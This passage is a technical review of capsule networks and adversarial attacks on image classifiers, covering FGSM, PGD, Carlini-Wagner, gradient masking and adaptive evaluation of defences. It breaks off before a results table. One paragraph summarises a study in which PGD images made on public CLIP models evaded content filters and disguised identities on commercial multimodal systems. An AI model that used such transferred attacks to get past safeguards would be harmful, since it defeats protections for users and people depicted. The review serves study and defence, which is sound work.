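# Capsule networks and reconstruction-based defences against adversarial examples

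## Capsule networks and adversarial attacks

A capsule network is an image classifier whose neurons work in small groups called capsules. A capsule's combined output represents one entity in the image, such as a pen stroke or a whole digit, and how it appears. Between 2018 and 2020, Geoffrey Hinton and several colleagues argued that this design resists adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model mislabels them while people still see the original class. The question is whether they were right, or whether their attacks were too weak to test the claim.

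Hinton's group first claimed resistance to adversarial attacks for a 2018 version of the capsule network, which used matrix-shaped capsules and EM routing. Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, used the network's ability to reconstruct its input to detect attacked images. Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) responded in *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* with an attack designed specifically for capsules. Much of the argument depends on what a capsule computes and how an attacker can exploit that computation.

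### The 2017 network

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) introduced CapsNet, the design behind most of this work. The researchers were responding to a problem they saw in convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers. A CNN slides small learned filters across an image, and each of its neurons outputs a single number, the strength of one feature at one place. Many CNNs then apply max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood and so loses the feature's exact position. That position matters because two strokes form a 7 only if they meet at a certain place and angle.

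A capsule outputs a vector whose length represents the probability that an entity is present. The vector's direction encodes the entity's pose, which here includes properties such as position, tilt and stroke width.

The network for 28×28 greyscale digits has three layers. The first applies 256 convolutional filters of 9×9 pixels and sets negative values to zero. The second is another 9×9 convolution, which moves two pixels at a time and groups its outputs into vectors of eight numbers, called primary capsules. There are 32 types of primary capsule at each point of a 6×6 grid, or 1,152 capsules in all. The last layer has ten class capsules, one per digit, with 16 numbers each.

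Between the second layer and the third, every primary capsule i yields a prediction for every class capsule j. The network multiplies the primary capsule's output uᵢ by a learned matrix Wᵢⱼ:

ûᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ

The result is a vote for the pose that a whole 7 would have, given the stroke's pose. Sabour and colleagues expected such matrices to work for unfamiliar viewpoints too, because the relation of a part to its whole stays the same when the whole digit shifts or tilts. The matrices account for about 1.5 million of the network's 6.8 million parameters, and the redrawing network described below adds another 1.4 million to that total.

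Each class capsule then takes a weighted sum of the votes it receives:

sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûᵢⱼ, where cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ)

The weights cᵢⱼ are the coupling coefficients. The formula on the right is a softmax, which turns the scores bᵢⱼ into positive weights that add up to 1. Each primary capsule divides one unit of weight among the ten classes, so more weight for one class means less for the others. All scores start at zero, so each class starts with a weight of one tenth.

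A squashing function keeps the direction of the sum and forces its length into the range from 0 to 1:

vⱼ = (‖sⱼ‖² / (1 + ‖sⱼ‖²)) · (sⱼ / ‖sⱼ‖)

A sum of length 0.1 shrinks to about 0.01, while a sum of length 3 comes out at 0.9. The network next compares each vote with the class output it helped to produce, and adds their dot product to the score:

bᵢⱼ ← bᵢⱼ + ûᵢⱼ · vⱼ

The dot product is large when the vote and the output point the same way. The network uses the new scores to recompute the coupling coefficients, then the sums, then the outputs. This loop is called routing-by-agreement. Sabour and colleagues recommended three rounds because more rounds tended to overfit the training data. The matrices stay fixed after training, but the network computes new coupling coefficients for every image, even at test time.

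A small example shows the loop at work. Take three parts, two classes A and B, and votes of two numbers each.

| Part | Vote for A | Vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.866) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.866) |

Every vote has length 1, so the votes for the two classes are equally strong. Because there are two classes, each part starts by giving each class a weight of 1/2. The weighted sum for A is (1.5, 0), which the squashing function turns into an output of length 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. The votes for B point in three directions 120 degrees apart and cancel, so B's output is zero.

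The first update raises each part's score for A from 0 to 0.69, the dot product of its vote for A with A's output, and leaves its score for B at 0. The softmax then gives A a weight of exp(0.69)/(exp(0.69) + 1), about 0.67. A's sum grows to (2.0, 0) and its length to about 0.80. A second update raises the weight to 0.82 and the length to 0.86. B remains at zero throughout. In this example, routing only increases a lead that the agreement of the votes had already produced. Most of that lead existed before any update, when an equal-weight sum gave A a length of 0.69 and B a length of 0.

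### Training, and the network that redraws its input

Sabour and colleagues trained the class capsules with a margin loss, which they computed for each class k and added up:

Lₖ = Tₖ max(0, 0.9 − ‖vₖ‖)² + 0.5 (1 − Tₖ) max(0, ‖vₖ‖ − 0.1)²

Tₖ is 1 if the image shows class k and 0 otherwise. The correct class's capsule adds to the loss when its length is below 0.9, and any other capsule does so when its length is above 0.1. If A is the correct class in the example, its final length of 0.86 adds about 0.002 to the loss and B adds nothing. Once every capsule is on the right side of its margin, the loss and its gradient are both exactly zero, which matters to an attacker.

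The loss has a second term for reconstruction. A decoder, a separate network of three fully connected layers, reconstructs the image from the class capsules. During training, Sabour and colleagues set every class capsule except the correct one to zero, so the decoder had only that capsule's 16 numbers to work from. They added the squared pixel difference between the reconstruction and the original to the loss, multiplied by 0.0005 so that it would not dominate the classification loss. They meant this term as a regulariser, which keeps a network from merely fitting its training labels, because a capsule has to encode the pose for the decoder to reconstruct the image accurately.

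Changing the 16 numbers one at a time and looking at the decoder's drawings showed what they stood for. One number almost always controlled the width of the digit. Others controlled stroke thickness, skew, or local details such as the size of the loop in a 6. At test time, when there is no true label to select the capsule, the decoder can use the winning capsule, which is the longest one. Qin and colleagues later built their detector on this method.

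On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, CapsNet had a test error of 0.25%, compared with 0.39% for a CNN with more than four times as many parameters. Extra routing helped only alongside reconstruction. With the reconstruction term, increasing the rounds of routing from one to three reduced the error from 0.29% to 0.25%, a difference of four images out of 10,000. Without it, the error was 0.34% with one round and 0.35% with three. The gap was wider on pairs of heavily overlapping digits, where CapsNet had an error of 5.2%, its one-round version 7.5% and a CNN 8.1%. Sabour and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on digits that were shifted but otherwise undistorted, and stopped training CapsNet early so that the two had equal accuracy. On digits with small rotations, stretches and other affine distortions, CapsNet then got 79% right and the CNN 66%.

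Five sets of images recur in the work on attacks:

- MNIST: 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels.
- Fashion-MNIST: greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, in the same format as MNIST.
- SVHN: colour photographs of digits in house numbers, on which a small CapsNet had an error of 4.3%.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, 32×32 pixels, on which seven CapsNets together had an error of 10.6%.
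- smallNORB: stereo greyscale photographs of toys from many angles, on which CapsNet's 2.7% was on a par with the best results of the time.

The CIFAR-10 result was only about as good as what CNNs achieved when first applied to that dataset. Sabour and colleagues attributed this partly to the images' backgrounds. A capsule network does best when it can account for everything in an image, and CIFAR-10 backgrounds vary too much for a network of reasonable size to model.

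### What counts as an adversarial example

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a deep network misclassify it, and that the same change often caused errors in a second network trained on different data. Let f(x) be the label that a model gives to image x, and let y be the correct label. The attacker looks for an altered image x′ = x + δ, with δ small. An untargeted attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack succeeds only if f(x′) = t, where t is a label the attacker chose beforehand. Qin and colleagues drew t at random from the wrong labels.

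Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, so a model that withstands untargeted attacks also withstands targeted ones, but the reverse does not follow. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) points out that, for this reason, people who propose an attack usually report targeted results and people who propose a defence usually report untargeted ones, which is the harder task in each case.

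The most common measure of an adversarial perturbation's size is the L∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The perturbation bound ε caps this distance. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes over all pixels, and L0 counts the pixels that changed. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, ε = 0.3 is a common bound for MNIST and 0.031, or 8 steps out of 256, is common for CIFAR-10. The MNIST bound can be about ten times larger because each pixel is essentially ink or no ink, so people can still read the digit through a good deal of grey.

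In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why such small changes suffice, using a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the total, then with n pixels and an average weight of size m, the total rises by εmn. For an MNIST image (n = 784) and ε = 0.25, the rise is 196m, the same as from switching 196 average pixels fully between black and white, each in the direction that raises the total. Random noise of the same size does little, because its effects mostly cancel. Under this attack, the error of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear to be vulnerable in the same way.

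A capsule network can choose a wrong class only if many votes for that class agree. The votes are vectors of 16 numbers, so they seldom agree by accident, but an attacker can calculate how to change each pixel to bring them closer together. This is possible because each vote is a linear function of a primary capsule, and every step from the pixels to the final capsule lengths is differentiable.

That calculation requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks them. Qin and colleagues let their black-box attacker know the model's architecture. They trained a substitute model with the same architecture, attacked it, and tested the resulting images on the target model.

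### Four standard attacks

Each attack below uses a loss L(x, y), a number that grows as the model's answer for the image x gets further from the label y. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), also from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

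The gradient ∇ₓL measures how the loss changes with each pixel. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by the full ε. It needs one backward pass and is exact for some linear models. When the loss is curved, FGSM is only a rough approximation, because the gradient at x may differ greatly from the gradient a distance ε away.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the one large step with many small ones. Their basic iterative method (BIM) starts at x₀ = x and repeats

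xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The clip operation keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid brightness range. Kurakin and colleagues set the step α to one grey level out of 255 and took 20 steps for ε = 16. A targeted attack replaces y with the target label t and subtracts the step to lower the loss for t. On a large photograph classifier, the iterative attacks caused more errors than FGSM at moderate values of ε and made finer changes to the image.

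Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, begins at a random point within the bound instead of at x itself:

x₀ = x + random noise within ε, then xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Π projects an image back onto the allowed set. Under an L∞ bound this is the same clipping as in BIM, so the practical difference is that PGD starts from a random point and can be repeated from many others. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. However, they tested conventional networks, so their results do not show how well PGD maximises the loss when gradients must pass through several rounds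 of routing.

They also used PGD for defence by training on the attacked images. This method, called adversarial training, kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 46% under their strongest attacks.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark for defences. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran plain PGD on public CLIP models, which match images with text, and showed the resulting images to commercial systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks meant to disguise a person's identity or evade content filters succeeded 22% to 100% of the time across six models, without access to any of their parameters.

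The fourth attack turns the problem round. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change that works, with no fixed bound. In the L2 version the attacker minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · g(x′), where g(x′) = max(max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ)

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, the raw score before the softmax. The function g measures how far the logit of the target class t falls below the largest other logit. It reaches zero when the two are equal, and κ sets the margin by which the attacker wants the target logit to exceed the others. A search over the constant c finds the best balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. To keep pixels in the valid range, Carlini and Wagner wrote the image as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimised over w, which can take any value. Because the attack sets no upper limit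 on distortion, it often succeeds on nearly every image, and the size of the change is then more informative than the success rate.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of the attack objective g. The best needed about a third of the distortion of the worst, which was cross-entropy, the loss that earlier work had mostly recommended. The choice of loss also matters for capsule networks, which output lengths instead of logits. An attacker who used the sign of the gradient to increase the margin loss would make no progress on confidently classified images, because the loss is flat there and the sign of a zero gradient is zero. Gu and colleagues took Zⱼ = log ‖vⱼ‖ as the logit and applied the usual softmax and cross-entropy. The probability of a class is then its share of the total length, so two capsules of lengths 0.8 and 0.2 get 80% and 20%.

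### Gradient masking

All four attacks follow gradients, so a model can look robust just because its gradients are useless to an attacker. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named this gradient masking. The gradient can be close to zero around an input even though larger changes to the input still alter the model's output. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can often find them on a smoother substitute model and transfer them to the original. In that paper's experiments, transferred images fooled one masked defence up to 71.25% of the time.

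In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that were broken, random or vanishing. Athalye and colleagues got past six of these completely and the other in part. One of the seven recoded each pixel as a row of ones and zeros, which has no usable gradient. Its designers had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 0% by running the recoding as normal in the forward direction and substituting a smooth approximation when they computed gradients. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

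They also listed symptoms by which a reader can suspect masking from published results alone:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on distortion still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not.
- A larger bound does not bring more success.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list may miss cases, so the absence of these symptoms proves little. One cause they named is vanishing or exploding gradients, which can occur when a defence repeatedly feeds a computation's output back in as input, because the unrolled chain behaves like a very deep network. Capsule routing is a short loop of this kind, with a softmax and a squashing function in every round. Gu and colleagues conjectured that routing obscures the gradients an attacker needs.

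### Why a defence must face an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. The case for requiring such attacks in evaluations rests largely on past results. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods that try to detect adversarial images rather than classify them correctly, and evaded all ten. One method used a second neural network as a detector, which was 98% accurate on MNIST against an attacker who did not know of it. They then combined the classifier and detector into a single function and attacked that. The attack succeeded every time, and the average L2 change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

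Carlini and Wagner's first attack on another of the ten detectors failed. This detector ran the network many times with random neurons switched off and flagged images on which the answers varied. It detected 60% of the adversarial images from an attack built on the merged-function recipe. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped there, the defence would have passed an adaptive test. They then worked out that their optimiser handled the scale of the detector's score badly, wrote a new loss that averaged over many random versions of the network, and succeeded on 98% of images. Even then, the detector forced them to make larger changes to the images. On MNIST, the changes came close to what people can notice, and on CIFAR-10 they were about five times larger than before, though still invisible.

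Detectors often performed differently on MNIST and CIFAR-10. One of the two best detectors on MNIST was useless on CIFAR-10, and Carlini and Wagner advised against judging any defence on MNIST alone. They also recommended reporting false positive rates, since a detector can catch every attack by flagging every input.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation by their own designers. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen of them from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one, using existing techniques and simpler attacks than the designers had tried. The designers' attacks had usually failed because of the loss they maximised. Some losses were hard to optimise, and others were poor proxies for success, so even a perfect optimiser could have maximised them without fooling the model. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences.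 A designer's failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless one can see why it failed. Attacking a capsule network that checks its own reconstructions is more demanding than attacking most defences, because the image must be misclassified and still produce a reconstruction close to itself.

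## The 2018 claim that matrix capsules resist attack

In *Matrix Capsules with EM Routing*, Hinton, Sabour and Frosst (2018) redesigned the capsule network they had introduced the year before, changing both the form of a pose and the way votes activate a capsule. They reported that the new version resisted white-box attacks far better than a CNN. Both changes matter for this claim because the usual explanation is that an attacker cannot easily fake agreement among votes.

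### Matrix poses and EM routing

Where CapsNet uses one vector for both pose and probability, Hinton and colleagues separated the two. Each of their capsules has a pose matrix M of 4×4 numbers and a separate activation a, a probability between 0 and 1. A lower-level capsule i votes for the pose of a higher-level capsule j by multiplying its own pose by a learned 4×4 matrix:

Vᵢⱼ = Mᵢ Wᵢⱼ

This saves parameters, since Wᵢⱼ has 16 numbers, while a matrix that maps one vector of 16 numbers to another has 256. It also preserves agreement between votes when the viewpoint changes. If the new viewpoint multiplies every part's pose by the same matrix T, each vote is also multiplied by T and becomes T Mᵢ Wᵢⱼ.

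The network then finds clusters among the votes using expectation-maximization (EM), a standard statistical method for fitting several Gaussians (bell-shaped clusters) to a set of points. EM alternates between an M-step, which fits each Gaussian to the points assigned to it, and an E-step, which reassigns the points. In EM routing, each higher-level capsule is a Gaussian and the votes are the points. The Gaussian's mean has 16 numbers and becomes the capsule's pose, and each of the 16 dimensions has its own variance.

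At the start, every lower-level capsule divides its weight equally among the higher-level capsules. The M-step multiplies each weight Rᵢⱼ by the activation aᵢ, so that parts which are probably absent count for little. For each dimension h it then computes the weighted mean and variance of the votes:

μⱼʰ = Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ Vᵢⱼʰ / Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ

(σⱼʰ)² = Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ (Vᵢⱼʰ − μⱼʰ)² / Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ

The spread of the votes determines whether the capsule becomes active:

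costʰ = (βᵤ + log σⱼʰ) Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ

aⱼ = logistic(λ(βₐ − Σₕ costʰ))

These formulas come from the principle of minimum description length, under which the best account of the data is the one that takes the least information to write down. If capsule j is off, each vote assigned to it takes a fixed amount of information to describe. If it is on, describing the cluster takes a single fixed amount, and each vote then takes more the farther it is from the mean. When the votes cluster tightly, turning the capsule on takes less information overall, and the logistic function turns the difference into a probability. The network learns βᵤ and βₐ, which set the fixed amounts, while λ rises on a preset schedule and makes the decision sharper from round to round.

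The E-step reassigns the votes. With pᵢⱼ as the probability density of vote i under capsule j's Gaussian, the new weight is

Rᵢⱼ = aⱼ pᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖ pᵢₖ

Each lower-level capsule thus shifts its weight towards active capsules whose clusters lie close to its votes. Hinton and colleagues normally ran three rounds.

Dynamic routing instead measures agreement with a dot product that depends on the cosine of the angle between a vote and the capsule's output, which cannot exceed 1. Halving the angle from 10 degrees to 5 raises the cosine only from 0.985 to 0.996. Hinton and colleagues listed this among CapsNet's deficiencies because it makes routing nearly insensitive to the difference between good and very good agreement. In EM routing, halving a cluster's spread in all 16 dimensions lowers its cost by 16 × log 2, or about 11, for every full vote assigned to it, however tight the cluster already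 was. If votes that nearly agree count for so little in EM routing, an attacker has to align the votes precisely.

### Why agreement might be hard to forge

Hinton and colleagues did not explain why their network should withstand attacks; they only reported that it did. The argument that people usually attach to the result combines their description of capsules with steps that readers added:

- A neuron in a CNN compares its input with a learned set of weights, whereas a capsule becomes active only if many incoming votes match one another. Hinton and colleagues state this outright.
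- Votes with many dimensions rarely agree by chance. Hinton and colleagues rely on this when they describe capsules as high-dimensional coincidence filters, and *whats wrong with convnets* (2018), a set of notes on a talk by Hinton, records it as his reason for trusting agreement.
- Small changes to the pixels scatter some of the votes, and routing then gives the scattered votes little weight. Readers supplied this step. Hahn, Pyeon and Kim (2019), in *Self-Routing Capsule Networks*, call it noise filtering and point out that CNNs have no mechanism for separating noisy channels from clean ones.
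- An attacker therefore needs a larger change to fool a capsule network than to fool a CNN. This too is the readers' inference.

A vote is very unlikely to land near the centre of a cluster by chance. If each of its 16 numbers independently had a one-in-ten chance of falling near the centre, the whole vote would land there on average once in 10¹⁶ tries. But an attacker who follows gradients changes the votes in a coordinated way, and a filter for uncoordinated noise may not remove those changes.

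An attacker can also target the layers below the routing. In the 2018 network, an ordinary convolutional layer followed by learned weighted sums produces the poses and activations of the primary capsules. An attacker who alters these values changes the votes before the routing compares them. An untargeted attack may only need to spread out the votes for the right class, without forming a convincing cluster for a wrong one, because the label goes to the most active capsule even if its activation is low.

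*Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules* (Peer, Stabinger and Rodríguez-Sánchez, 2018) uses the activation formula to challenge the claim that capsules need agreement to become active. If training makes βₐ large enough, a capsule turns on even when the votes disagree. In the EM-routing networks trained for the paper, the activations of hidden capsules varied about as much among images of a single class as among images of all classes, so those capsules hardly responded to what the image showed. These networks reached only 83% accuracy on smallNORB, far below the original, and may have been poorly trained. They still show that the architecture does not guarantee that active capsules have agreeing votes, which the argument for robustness depends on.

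Hahn and colleagues tested the argument more directly by building capsules that need no agreement. In their self-routing network, each capsule routes its vote using its own pose, without comparing the vote with others. They gave all their models the same convolutional base, changed only the last layers, and attacked each model only on images it had classified correctly. Under FGSM at ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the CNNs were more vulnerable than the capsule networks, as Hinton and colleagues had found. The self-routing network was the most robust. This supports an advantage for capsules under FGSM, but agreement can hardly be the reason for it.

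### The attacks on smallNORB

Hinton and colleagues chose smallNORB because it tests shape recognition with little help from colour or background. It contains 50 toys painted matte green, ten in each of five classes: airplanes, cars, trucks, humans and animals. A stereo camera photographed each toy from 18 directions and nine heights under six lighting conditions. Half the toys in each class are for training and half for testing, which gives 24,300 stereo pairs in each set. Hinton and colleagues shrank the images to 48×48 pixels and fed the networks 32×32 crops.

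The capsule model had one convolutional layer, a layer of primary capsules, two convolutional capsule layers and five class capsules. It had 310,000 parameters and misclassified 1.8% of test images, or 1.4% when its answers were averaged over several crops. The CNN had two convolutional layers with max-pooling and a fully connected layer of 1,024 neurons. It had 4.2 million parameters and misclassified 5.2% of test images. Hinton and colleagues chose this CNN after an extensive search over filter sizes, channel numbers and learning rates, so it was a fair baseline on clean images. They did not report choosing or training it for robustness.

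Hinton and colleagues attacked both models mainly with FGSM, because its single setting, ε, makes it easy to compare models whose gradients differ greatly in size. As ε grew, the CNN lost accuracy much faster than the capsule model. At an ε as small as 0.2, the CNN's accuracy was well below the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common classes. The capsule model never fell below 20% under the untargeted attack. Targeted FGSM, averaged over the five possible target classes, also succeeded less often against the capsule model. They also reported that the capsule model was much more robust to BIM, the iterative version of FGSM, but gave neither the step size nor the number of steps.

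Hinton and colleagues normalised each image to zero mean and unit variance, so an ε of 0.2 was probably a fifth of a standard deviation in brightness, not a fifth of the range from black to white. The two models also differed in accuracy by about three percentage points before any attack. When Hinton and colleagues compared the models on unfamiliar viewpoints, they removed this difference by stopping the capsule model's training early, and the capsule model still made about 30% fewer errors. They described no such matching for the attacks. The initial gap is too small to explain the attack results, but the viewpoint experiment was better controlled.

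The argument from agreement could explain why accuracy did not fall below 20%. If an attacker can break up the votes for the right class but cannot assemble a cluster for a wrong one, the network's answers should become close to random, leaving accuracy near chance. Alternatively, FGSM's single step may have been too crude and missed adversarial examples that smaller steps would find.

Peer and colleagues later ran both kinds of attack on an EM-routing network trained on smallNORB. The accuracies that remained were:

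| ε, with pixels from 0 to 1 | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28.4% | 7.1% |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 0.02% |
| 0.5 | 14.4% | 0% |

Accuracy levels off at around 15% under FGSM, while PGD reduces the same network's accuracy to zero. The experiment is not an exact replication. Peer and colleagues used another researcher's implementation because Hinton and colleagues had released no code, and they used smaller images and a different pixel scale. They also didn't attack a CNN on smallNORB, so the table doesn't show whether capsules keep an advantage over CNNs. It does show that accuracy can level off under FGSM because of the attack, even when the network has no robustness left at that bound.

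An accuracy floor at large ε is also suspicious more generally, because on a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any image into uniform grey, and no classifier can then recover the label. Tramèr and colleagues, discussing a different defence, treated an accuracy of nearly 40% at this bound as a sign of gradient masking. Hinton and colleagues reported a lower figure on a different scale, so the same conclusion does not automatically apply to their result. But their floor needed testing with a stronger attack before anyone treated it as a property of capsules. Accuracy at a fixed ε also cannot show how small a successful change can be. Michels, Uelwer and colleagues later compared this in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2019).

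### What the gradient check ruled out

Hinton and colleagues did check for one form of gradient masking, which Brendel and Bethge (2017) had recently exposed in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. An earlier paper had proposed protecting networks by saturation, which means training neurons to operate at the flat ends of their response curves. Brendel and Bethge trained such a network and found that it kept 96.6% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary one. The attack mostly failed for numerical reasons. More than 98% of the gradient's elements were exactly zero, and the rest were 16 orders of magnitude smaller than in the ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images every element was zero, so FGSM left the image unchanged.

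Brendel and Bethge then made the neurons' response curves less steep while computing the gradient, and used the resulting images to attack the original saturated network. This small fix to the attack reduced the network's accuracy to 1.7%, which showed that the network had never been robust.

Hinton and colleagues found a smaller share of zero gradient elements in the capsule model than in their CNN. The capsule gradients were smaller than the CNN's, but by two orders of magnitude instead of 16. This is good evidence against the failure that Brendel and Bethge described. FGSM was changing the images, and a hundredfold reduction in gradient size does not affect an attack that uses only the gradient's signs, because a computer stores small numbers with about the same relative precision as larger ones.

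The check is much weaker evidence that the signs pointed the attacker in a useful direction, because counting zeros cannot detect a misleading gradient. Athalye and colleagues note that a defence built entirely from differentiable operations can still mislead an attacker if following its gradient does not raise the loss over longer distances.

The size of the gradients is also ambiguous. A robust model would have small gradients, because small changes to its input would barely affect its output. But the logistic function in each capsule also shrinks gradients when the capsule is confident. Its slope is a(1 − a), which is 0.25 at an activation of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99, and the gradient passes through one of these functions in every capsule layer. A hundredfold difference could come from robustness, from the logistic functions, or from different scales in the losses used for the two models.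 Hinton and colleagues claimed only that numerical instability was not the sole cause of the robustness. In 2021, Gu and colleagues examined whether routing hides useful gradients.

Hinton and colleagues did not report an attack on the class scores before the logistic function is applied, which would have removed one source of gradient shrinkage, or a random search within the perturbation bound, which would have needed no gradients. They did report one attack that does not use the capsule model's gradients.

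### Transferred attacks

For this black-box test, Hinton and colleagues made adversarial images with a CNN and tested the capsule model and a second CNN on them. The capsule model did not do noticeably better than the second CNN. The paper describes the test in two sentences and gives no accuracies.

The result matters because robustness depends on which images within the bound fool the model, however an attacker finds them. If an image made with a CNN fools the capsule model, a white-box attacker can use that same image. The capsule model's accuracy against the best white-box attack can therefore be no higher than its accuracy on the transferred images. If Hinton and colleagues had published both figures at the same ε, readers could have checked whether the transferred images fooled the model more often than white-box FGSM did, which would have been a clear sign of gradient masking.

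The comparison also seems to favour capsules. The attacker made the images with a CNN, so one would expect them to transfer more easily to another CNN than to a network with matrix poses and EM routing. But the capsule model gained no noticeable benefit from its different architecture, or from requiring votes to agree, even though the attacker had not tried to produce agreement.

*Effectiveness of the Recent Advances in Capsule Networks* (2022), a review, concludes from the black-box result that the white-box methods were probably not effective against capsules. That is plausible, but the result alone does not establish it. Transferred attacks are usually weaker than white-box ones, so capsules could do only as well as another model against them and still have a real advantage under a strong white-box attack.

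This advantage would, however, be narrower than general robustness and less useful against an attacker who can train their own CNN. Hinton and colleagues made only the narrower claim in their abstract, which mentions only white-box attacks and their baseline CNN. Gu and colleagues likewise described the advantage as found "under popular attack protocols".

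## Capsule and convolutional networks compared under the same attacks

The attacks on smallNORB fixed the size of the change to each image and measured the remaining accuracy. An attacker can instead change an image until the network misclassifies it, then measure the change. In *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, Michels, Uelwer, Upschulte and Harmeling did this with four attacks on four datasets and concluded that sufficiently sophisticated attacks fool CapsNets as easily as CNNs. The results from two of the attacks largely support this conclusion. The other two make the capsule models look much more robust, but there are good reasons to distrust those results.

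### Networks of equal accuracy

Michels and colleagues trained a CNN and a CapsNet on each dataset and chose designs with almost the same accuracy before any attack:

| Dataset | CNN | CapsNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.39% | 99.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.90% | 92.65% |
| SVHN | 92.57% | 92.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.22% | 88.21% |

None of these accuracies was state of the art, but they matched, which avoids one objection to the 2018 comparison, that the capsule model started about three points ahead.

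CapsNets are hard to train, so the architecture differed between datasets. For MNIST, Michels and colleagues used the 2017 network with 64 filters in its first layer instead of 256. For Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, they put two convolutional layers in front of the capsules. The CIFAR-10 model had three convolutional capsule layers and an extra "none of the above" category for votes that belong to no class. Differences in results between datasets may therefore be due to the architectures. All four models used dynamic routing, so the results apply directly to the 2017 design but only indirectly to the claim about matrix capsules.

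The Carlini-Wagner attack needs a raw score for each class, and a CapsNet outputs lengths between 0 and 1. Michels and colleagues converted each length F into a score:

Z = arctanh(2F − 1) = ½ ln(F / (1 − F))

This undoes the squashing function. Since F = ‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²), the ratio F / (1 − F) is ‖s‖², and Z is ln ‖s‖, the logarithm of the capsule's length before squashing. The attacker no longer has to work with squashed lengths, which barely change once they are close to 1.

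### Three more attacks

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, is an untargeted white-box attack that treats the network as if it were linear. If the score of each class k were fₖ(x) = wₖ · x + bₖ, the distance from an image of class y to the boundary with class k would be

dₖ = (f_y(x) − fₖ(x)) / ‖w_y − wₖ‖

DeepFool computes this distance for every wrong class and moves the image straight to the nearest boundary. Real networks are nonlinear, so the image usually falls short of the boundary or overshoots it. The attack then makes a new linear approximation at that point and repeats the step until the label changes. Michels and colleagues limited the size of each step because this gave better results.

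The boundary attack needs only the network's answers, not its gradients, so gradient masking cannot stop it. Brendel and Bethge, who had exposed the saturated network described above, designed it with Jonas Rauber. The attack starts from an image with so much random noise that the network already gets it wrong. Each step combines a random move with a small move towards the original image, and the attacker keeps the result only if the network still gives a wrong label. The image moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers as it gets closer to the original, though this may take a great many steps.

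A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors when added to many different images. Michels and colleagues built theirs using FGSM. They took a batch of images that the network still classified correctly with the current pattern added, computed an FGSM change for each, and added the average of these changes to the pattern. They repeated this until accuracy fell below 50%. They split the test set into ten parts and computed ten patterns on each.

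### How large a change each attack needed

No attack had a limit on distortion, so the size of the change is the measure of robustness. The table gives the average L2 distance, with the CNN first and the CapsNet second:

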